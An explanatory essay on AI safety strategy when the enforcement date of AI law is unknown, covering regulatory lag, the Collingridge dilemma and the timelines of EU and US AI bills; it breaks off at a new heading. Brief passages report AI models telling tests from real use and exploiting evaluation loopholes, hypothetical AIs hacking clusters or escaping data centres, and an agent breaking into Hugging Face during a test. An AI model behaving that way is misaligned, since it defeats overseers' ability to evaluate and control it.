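# AI Safety Strategy When the Date of Government Regulation Is Unknown

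## What it means to plan around an unknown date for AI law

AI safety strategy is the choice of which work to do, and in what order, to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. The work ranges from technical research and testing to company policy and the drafting of laws, and nearly all of it depends at some point on what governments do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, lists new legal duties in the European Union, South Korea and California, many of them about transparency, and finds that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary. Nobody knows when or whether stronger rules will come. Anyone planning safety work has to make an assumption about this, but many planners never write it down.

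Suppose two safety teams each work at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models). Both think a model could, within a few years, help someone build a biological weapon, but one team expects enforceable testing rules in a year and the other expects none this decade.

The two teams could agree on everything about the technology and still do different work because they expect the law at different times. The first team, which expects it soon, works on tests in a form that a regulator could adopt, sets up records that an outside examiner could check, and answers officials' questions about what a test can and cannot measure. It spends little time on rivals who skip testing, since it expects the law to bind them soon too. The second team, which doesn't expect a law soon, has no use for most of this work. It tries to persuade its own management to hold back any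 model that fails a test, works on safeguards cheap enough for a company to keep voluntarily, and perhaps seeks an agreement with the rivals. If the first team is wrong about the date, it will have a good testing protocol that nobody has to run. If the second is wrong, officials will write the rule without help from people who know the tests well, and may make poor tests a legal requirement.

Binding regulation means rules that a public authority can enforce on AI developers with penalties or orders. A company's published promise to test its models is a voluntary commitment, however detailed. A binding rule's arrival date is the first day an authority can enforce it, which may be years after a legislature passes it. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the European Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*,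 a short briefing on the expert review of the same name.

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which someone expects a piece of work to reduce risk, and the assumptions each step needs. In the first team's theory, roughly, the team writes good tests, officials adopt them, the law obliges every frontier developer to run them, and an authority stops the release of models that fail. The last two steps work only from the arrival date onward. If a dangerous model comes out before then, the team's work will not have prevented its release, even if the earlier steps went perfectly.

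### Two clocks

Whether a law arrives soon enough depends on how quickly both AI capabilities and the law develop. Let $L$ be the date the law arrives, $D$ the date AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe, and $E$ the date after which no law can change the outcome. The law comes in time if $L < D$. It comes late if $D \le L < E$, when the danger already exists but enforcement can still make a difference. For planning purposes, it never comes if $L \ge E$ or if no law arrives at all.

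Whether a law arrives in time depends on $D$ as well as on the year the law takes effect. A rule that takes effect in 2029 is in time if $D$ falls in 2032 and late if $D$ fell in 2027, so two people with the same forecast of legislation can need opposite strategies because they disagree about $D$. People can also change $D$. If a developer holds back a dangerous model for a year and its rivals do the same, $D$ moves later, and a law that would have been late may arrive in time. $D$ also differs from one danger to another. AI systems might become able to cripple a power grid years before they could escape human control, and a statute that took effect between those two dates would be late for the first danger and in time for the second.

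$E$ is the hardest of the dates to estimate, and whether late law is worth planning for depends on the time between $D$ and $E$. Environmental regulation has mostly come in that interval. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have managed technological dangers, gives the example of cars, which people started to clean up only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Control did catch up, but the article counts this as success only where nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Someone who is relaxed about late AI law is making the same assumption about AI harms, where it has been tested much less.

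### Why law tends to run behind

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes what scholars of regulation call the pacing problem, in which technology often moves too fast for laws, regulations and the legal system to adapt. Legislatures have to deliberate and regulators have to consult, and neither process gets shorter when a laboratory makes faster progress. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), a blog post, also attributes the problem to people quickly adopting new tools and expecting better ones, and to government becoming more dysfunctional and less able to adapt.

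The gap can leave a new danger with no rule, or leave an old rule covering something that no longer matters. Winter and Bullock illustrate the second problem with the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. AI may face both problems. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) warns that legislation aimed at old risks may miss new ones, such as harm from many AI agents interacting, and notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 less than 100 days apart. International rules are slower still. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contrasts negotiations that take years with AI systems that change monthly or even weekly.

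Such comparisons are vivid, but a release is a crude unit. GPT-5.1 was an update to GPT-5, and the number of days between two version numbers tells little about how much more dangerous the second one is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, is more careful. It writes $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ for the typical interval between consequential capability changes reaching deployment, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ for the time that people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. A timing mismatch exists when

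$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}.$$

It does not follow that control is losing ground. That is a separate claim, about rates of growth:

$$\frac{dC_{\text{AI}}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\text{control}}}{dt},$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for capability and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the ability to control it, and it needs measures of both that can justify the comparison. Suppose a consequential change reaches users every three months and an adequate response takes nine. Officials are then always about three changes behind. If they build enough margin into each response to cover the next few changes, they can stay three behind indefinitely and nothing gets worse. If each change adds more danger than each response removes, the gap widens.

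But even a constant lag can be ruinous for someone planning around a date, because a single change could carry AI past $D$ while the response to it is still nine months away.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not a second one, which David Collingridge described in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

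*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the mechanism as a conflict between knowledge and control. Early on, a technology is still easy to change, but its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and rearrange their habits and businesses around it. That process also gives companies, workers and customers an interest in keeping things as they are. Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know, at the start, what to put in it.

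Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Waiting may also produce less knowledge than Collingridge's account implies. Their review reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Officials who wait could therefore lose the chance to control AI without gaining the knowledge they were waiting for.

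The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions, and Collingridge himself thought it could be overcome. Civil aviation and nuclear power both carry risks that are hard to calculate, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that societies have managed them well because competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, engineers could build in redundant safety systems, and almost nobody opposed strict control in principle. However, the article, which predates today's language models, places AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers so many activities that lawmakers can easily regulate the wrong ones. A law confined to frontier developers would have a much narrower target because few companies train frontier models, but it would lack the political consensus that supported strict control of aviation and nuclear power.

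Economists have also looked for rules that do not require knowing a technology's harms in advance. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about its technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass. The paper shows that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow per unit of time, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm's preferences or way of learning. It is also the only such mechanism that is time-consistent, meaning roughly that the regulator has no reason to abandon it later. This somewhat weakens Collingridge's first horn, since a regulator can set a pace before knowing what the harms are. But someone must still be able to enforce the cap, so a strategy that relies on one depends on when regulation arrives as much as any other strategy does.

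### A timing assumption inside a bill

Advocates of AI governance proposals seldom give dates for what their proposals depend on. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five American proposals: OpenAI's 2023 account of its own approach to frontier risk, a civil society plan called Zero Trust AI Governance, a paper by 24 scholars, a framework from four US senators, and California's bill SB-1047. For each, the CSET team asked why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how, and then worked out what had to be true for the proposal to succeed.

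The team wrote that timing matters, but the proposals left out the question of when to govern and rarely discussed the order in which their mechanisms should come. In a footnote, the team conceded that it had phrased the assumptions in the present tense despite a major uncertainty about whether the proposals' writers thought the conditions already held or expected them to hold later.

SB-1047 shows why. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models above a computing-power threshold and aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that do $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down fully, and hire an outside auditor whose report would go to the state's Attorney General. A state agency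 would have set the auditing requirements and, from 2027, updated the definition of a covered model.

The conditions in the table come from the bill's provisions and from the assumptions Narayanan and colleagues identified. The deadlines are inferred from how the parts of the bill depend on one another.

| What must be true | By when |
|---|---|
| The state agency employs people who can write technical audit requirements | Early enough for auditors to prepare |
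| Independent auditors exist, with the skill and the access to examine frontier models | Before the first audit falls due |
| The computing threshold still picks out the dangerous models | From the first day of the law until the agency can revise the definition |
| Developers can fully shut down a model, and computing providers can cut off a customer | Before anyone runs a model capable of critical harm |
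| No model capable of critical harm is already in use | On the arrival date, if the law is to come in time |

The second row looks weakest. Four of the five proposals assume a working audit industry exists, and the CSET team points to research that found auditors were not independent enough and audit standards were poorly scoped. If Newsom had signed the bill and a competent audit profession had then taken three years to form, the audit duty could have become enforceable on schedule but produced reports of little use. This theory of change therefore depends on competent auditors as well as on when the law arrives.

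Voluntary plans have the same weakness. OpenAI's proposal, published in October 2023, relied on its Superalignment team to solve the problem of aligning very capable systems with human intentions, but the company had disbanded that team by May 2024.

### Three questions about the date

The legal scholar Chesterman (2023) argues that the real question for emerging technologies is now when to regulate them, not whether. "When" can refer to when governments will regulate or when they should. A planner also has to decide how to act in the meantime.

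Predicting when AI law will come means considering elections, lobbying, incidents and the slowness of legislatures. Deciding when it should come is a separate question, which depends on the harm done by acting early and by acting late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in tightly connected systems the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early intervention often just adds up. For example, if expected harm doubles with every quarter of delay, a year's wait makes it sixteen times as large, while a year of unneeded safety checks costs four times as much as one quarter of them. The argument depends on harm compounding, which the paper claims only for certain cases. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, argue that governments have been bad at predicting technology and that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place, so an early mistake can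 do harm for a long time. If they are right, the burden of early law does not simply add up either.

People easily slide from one of these questions to another. Someone convinced that testing rules should exist by next year starts planning as though they will, which may be how the first safety team chose its date. The reverse happens when an analyst who thinks a treaty is unlikely starts to treat it as undesirable, or stops asking what would make it likely.

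Winter and Bullock distinguish more clearly than most between whether a law is likely and whether it is desirable. They think a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development has no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future, and they also think it would be bad policy. They ask readers who reject the second judgement to support their programme of building up government expertise anyway, while continuing to campaign for stronger measures. Their case for starting now explicitly assumes that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that begins once the danger is unmistakable will probably finish too late.

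The two teams can decide what to work on without a good forecast of the date. They could compare their Monday lists and ask what each task would be worth if rules came next year, and if they never came. Careful records of test results would be valuable in both cases. A protocol written for one particular draft law would be worth little if rules never came, so how much time it deserves depends on how likely the early date is.

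## How long AI laws take to reach enforcement

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. California's SB 53, a much narrower law, went from introduction to enforcement in about a year. A proposal must go through several steps before it can be enforced, and legislators, governors and agencies have stopped or delayed AI laws at most of them.

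### The stages of arrival

A law starts as a proposal, passes a legislature and gets a signature. Its duties begin on its effective date. Its arrival date, when an authority can start penalising anyone who breaks those duties, is the same day or later. Even then, the law may change little until the authority has the staff and knowledge to use its power.

Proposals often stall over which committee should handle them. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page federal draft of June 2026, would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A select committee on AI might avoid this, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

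Pressure from outside the legislature can stop a bill. Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling it "an unfixable bill", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026), but even if he succeeds, the law will have been delayed by a year.

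California also lost a year when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025, but by then Senator Wiener had dropped the requirements that developers get outside audits and be able to shut their models down.

A signed law can change before anyone has to comply with it. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and legislators later postponed the start of its main duties to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement centered on notices to the public. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the rewrite came before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. A lawsuit may be able to weaken a law even if it never reaches a judgment.

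The EU's delay came just as late. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, and postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were running late.

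### Dates and lags

The table measures time from signature because many news reports treat a law as being in place once it is signed. The EU Act has several rows because its parts take effect on different dates.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Enforceable from | Signature to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2026 (duties from August 2025) | 26 months |
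| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 42 months |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 50 months |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 12 months |
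| Illinois SB 315, audits | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | 2028 | About 18 months |

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, less than two months after it was signed, but it placed no immediate obligations on developers. Duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year after that. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

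The state laws took effect faster and require less. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes them. SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act has similar disclosure and reporting duties and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether a developer follows its safeguards, and it gave developers and auditors until 2028 to prepare.

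These few laws suggest that the more a law demands, the later companies have to comply. A company can write and publish a document in three months, but to be audited it must first find auditors. There are too few cases to establish a rule, and the table over-represents bills that became law, since most are never signed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, about one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Few of those concerned frontier models, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

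### The federal route in 2026

Congress tried to override state AI laws before passing any AI safety law of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach one to that year's defence bill also failed. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act as the third attempt.

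Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft on 4 June 2026. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. These federal duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

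The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills, eleven by Saxena's count, so each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The science committee cleared its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees that day and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

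On 17 September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the pieces could be recombined into one bill eligible for a floor vote in December. A day earlier Brett Guthrie, the chair of the responsible committee, declined to commit to a date for a committee vote and said it might not come until the next year. The source for Guthrie's remark is weak, a blog post that looks like a repost of a news report (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*), but later events proved him right.

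Neither the hearing nor the floor vote appears to have happened by early December. Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill on 19 November but had not released the full text by 29 November. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), from 4 December, describes several bills in circulation, no consensus on which ideas should survive, and hopes that had shifted to the next Congress. When that Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, any bill that hasn't passed expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and wait for new committee referrals.

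The delay has political as well as procedural causes. Democrats won both chambers in November, and a party about to gain power has less reason to accept a compromise it negotiated in the minority. Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting the concessions in the current bill. The election may therefore have made a strong law more likely but an early one less likely. But Democrats will have only 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills and the 67 needed to override a veto, and President Trump has so far preferred voluntary accords.

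### What would bind, and when, under the FRONTIER Act

The bill as introduced will probably lapse, but it is still worth reading closely because Trahan is building on it and it shows how one statute can take effect on several dates. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and sorts their developers into tiers. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development within the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

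| Time | What begins |
|---|---|
| Day of enactment | The Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders; developers must publish a report with each new frontier model; states lose power over the same subjects |
| By 180 days | Officials issue rules for frameworks and for licensing independent verifiers, and open a channel for incident reports |
| By 1 year | Large developers must have a published framework, hire a compliance auditor and register |
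| By 1 year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets a licence | Very large developers must hire a verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate |
| At least every 6 months after that | The verifier reports to the government |

The 180-day deadlines apply to officials, and agencies often miss such deadlines. The verifier's start date is even less certain, because someone must first set up a suitable organisation, apply for a licence and get it. If officials issue the licensing rules on time and take another six months to license the first verifier, the largest developers would have up to two years from enactment before they had to hire one. The drafters seem to have had doubts about the supply of verifiers too, because they asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether the market has enough capacity and independence.

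The emergency power, by contrast, would have no waiting period. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model on a preliminary finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Anyone who defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison.

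On the first day, though, the Secretary would have little information about which models are dangerous. The bill's framework requirements, audits and incident-reporting channel would not yet exist, nor would the verifiers, who must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would first have to be appointed. For up to a year or two, the government could stop a dangerous model but would depend on leaks, voluntary disclosures and visible accidents to find out about one.

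### Preemption

Federal preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws on the same matter, could delay the arrival of regulation. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is aimed at.

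The bar would apply from enactment, but the federal framework duty would start up to a year later, and incident reporting would depend on a channel that officials would have 180 days to build. If courts adopt the reading in the sponsors' summary, a developer that has had to follow a published framework in California since January 2026 could have no enforceable framework duty for most of a year. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing state duties survive. A planner who knew only that Congress had passed an AI safety law might miss this possible gap.

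Duration also matters. Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and Keith reports that he criticised a three-year provision in the FRONTIER Act. The three-year limit was in the June draft, but the bill as introduced has no end date, so his objection applies to it even more strongly. Trahan's November outline would turn the clause into "floor preemption", which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place. That would remove most of the risk of regulation becoming weaker, although someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

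Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, makes the main argument for one national rule, which is that states can define AI products differently or impose conflicting duties. He says the cost falls hardest on smaller businesses. The argument is reasonable for AI law in general, but it is weaker against the three state laws that the FRONTIER Act targets, because they are aimed at frontier developers and few small businesses train models with $10^{26}$ operations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who objected that the June draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". Much of the dispute depends on whether Congress would update a federal rule as quickly as the states have been passing theirs, and its record so far gives little reason to expect that.

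The executive branch has also tried to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws, and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the agency has such authority. Until a court decides, nobody can be sure that a state law in force this year will be enforceable next year.

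### From months of lag to capability

A lag in months doesn't say much until it is set against the speed of AI progress. One way to do this uses the 50% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then over a lag of $m$ months it grows by a factor of

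$$g = 2^{m/d}.$$

Recent estimates of $d$ are around four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with nearly seven months for the whole series since 2019.

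| Lag | Where it occurs | Growth if $d$ is 7 months | If $d$ is 4 months | If $d$ is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | SB 53, signature to enforcement | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2× |
| 12 months | EU duties to EU enforcement powers | 3× | 8× | 17× |
| 18 months | SB 315, signature to audits | 6× | 23× | 71× |
| 24 months | FRONTIER Act, enactment to a hired verifier (assumed above) | 11× | 64× | about 300× |

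If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times in 18 months and six times in 24. If models can handle 16-hour tasks when a governor signs a law, their successors would handle tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, by the time audits begin 18 months later. After 24 months, the figure would be about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

These numbers are extrapolated from a range where measurements are already uncertain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks long enough to make the model fail. The best models now succeed at most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on a few very long ones and on the shape of the fitted curve. Nobody can yet check whether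 the trend holds beyond 16 hours, and the choice of doubling time alone changes the 24-month projection by a factor of more than 25.

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and METR's January 2026 table put its time horizon at 214 minutes. By March 2026, five months before enforcement could begin, METR had measured a model at 16 hours or more. That is at least a fourfold rise in seven months, consistent with a doubling time of about four months or less.

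A horizon 64 times longer doesn't make a model 64 times more dangerous, because the measure comes largely from software tasks and danger also depends on safeguards and on who has access. Converting a delay into doublings is more useful for judging how outdated a rule may be by the time it is enforced. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If better training methods let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the Act wouldn't cover that model until Congress amended it. With four or six doublings between signature and enforcement, drafters have to guess what a dangerous model will look like several generations ahead.

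### Partial arrival

Some laws on frontier AI are already in force. Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise a developer for failing to publish or follow its safety framework. New York's disclosure duties begin in 2027 and Illinois's audits in 2028. None of these laws appears to let a state official order a dangerous model off the market. In the EU, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on a provider that refuses. But this power applies to models on the European market, and a developer can train a model and use it internally elsewhere.

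A planner therefore needs a separate date for each legal power. The safety team that expected testing rules within a year was counting on both compulsory tests and a power to stop models that fail them. SB 53 supports part of that plan. It requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, so the team's tests could appear in a document the state can enforce. But it doesn't require every developer to use the same tests, and the company still decides whether to release a model. The team could ask its managers to include a promise in the published framework to hold back models that fail. California can already penalise a company for breaking such a promise, though the company could also rewrite the framework and publish its reasons. The promise would therefore be stronger than an ordinary company pledge but weaker than a legal power to stop a model.

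A plan that needs a public authority to halt a model inside an American company should assume that power does not yet exist, however many disclosure laws are in force. A proposed power may also fail to cover the danger that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a covered system. Rules would be due 90 days after enactment, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach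 began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might not have applied to it.

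## How planners estimate when binding rules will arrive

Once a governor or president has signed an AI law, anyone can look up when its duties and penalties begin. The United States has no strong federal rules yet, so planners also have to guess when they will be signed. Most people base that guess on a general view of what makes governments act. Some expect law to follow growing concern more or less automatically. Others think legislatures are too slow, or that only a disaster will move them. Lawyers who follow Congress mostly count votes. The AI incidents of 2026 and the official responses to them provide only a little evidence for choosing between these views.

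### Law as the default response

In late 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that many people worried about AI were relying on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity". In their scenarios, an AI model might hack a large computing cluster or try to escape its data centre, and people would forget the incident as quickly as they forget an oil spill. Barnett found this implausible because governments were already paying attention to systems that had done little harm. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction. He thought most of this attention came from impressive language models rather than campaigning, so he expected better models to attract more.

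Barnett's best argument is that AI progress is now visible. If capabilities grow over years, in products that millions of people use, officials can learn about a danger from a weak model before it appears in a strong one. They would not get that warning if a small team made a breakthrough in a basement, as in an older picture of AI risk, because no government can regulate a project it has never heard of. Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulation, question it after altering its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or check its answers with a second model that acts as a lie detector.

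The weakest step in Barnett's argument is from attention to lasting duties. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so Barnett's most prominent evidence lasted less than fifteen months. Much also depends on the word "sensible". Barnett thought governments often get technology law wrong, citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break digital locks even for people who infringed nobody's copyright. Well before 2035, Congress could require a deception test that fails to catch deceptive models.

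### Governments that are too slow

Siméon Campos reached a more pessimistic view by starting from when the technology might arrive. In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022), he asked how strategy should differ depending on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, arrives before or after 2030. If it arrives before 2030, he put a 70% chance on national policy having no strong positive effect. By "strong" he meant measures like forcing laboratories to isolate their best models from outside networks during training, which goes far beyond what California's disclosure law requires.

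Campos argued that policy has to pass through several slow stages. Advocates raise awareness, public opinion shifts, politicians notice that their voters care, and serious laws get written only after that. He thought the US government would need strong public support before it acted on extreme risks, and that such a large shift in opinion would probably take more than seven years. AI legislation so far supports his view that the later stages are slow. Even the EU, which was willing to legislate, took 38 months to get from a proposal to a signed act.

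Campos's estimate for public opinion looks too slow. The law firm briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterms, less than four years after he wrote, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll is limited as evidence about AI because the question combined it with data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and people who oppose a data center near their home don't necessarily want tests of frontier models. Still, AI became a major election issue sooner than Campos expected, and no federal law of the strength he had in mind followed. He may turn out to be right about the result but wrong about which stage caused the delay.

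The argument also depends on the assumption that public opinion has to change before governments regulate. A government that sees AI as a threat to national security might act without waiting for voters, especially if it learns about the danger from classified work or a developer's own tests.

### No fire alarm

Barnett and Campos both expect public concern to grow as AI improves. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that people who wait for this to happen before acting will wait too long, because there is "no fire alarm" for AGI. He thought a real fire alarm is useful because everyone in the building knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

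Yudkowsky based this on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When two actors sat with them pretending not to care, the figure fell to 10%, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke. Each person looked calm while checking whether the others were worried, and so helped persuade them that nothing was wrong. He expected that people would always be able to explain away the evidence about AI, as they could the smoke.

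Experts may not give warning either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. If the people closest to an invention can be that wrong, a legislature that waits for experts to agree may still be waiting when the danger arrives. A planner who intends to start work on regulation "once it becomes obvious" is also relying on a warning that may not come.

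However, societies do respond to dangers without an alarm, even while people still dispute them. Usually a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Even when there is an alarm, people often ignore it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed put while a fire alarm rang. On this view, a planner should compare how quickly concern and AI capabilities are growing instead of waiting for one decisive event.

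The autumn of 2026 gave some support to both sides. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported that a researcher had quit Anthropic, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter with much the same message (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). Concern was clearly spreading, but the danger was not common knowledge, because President Trump, who signs federal laws, called the warnings a "hoax" in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

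### Law after disaster

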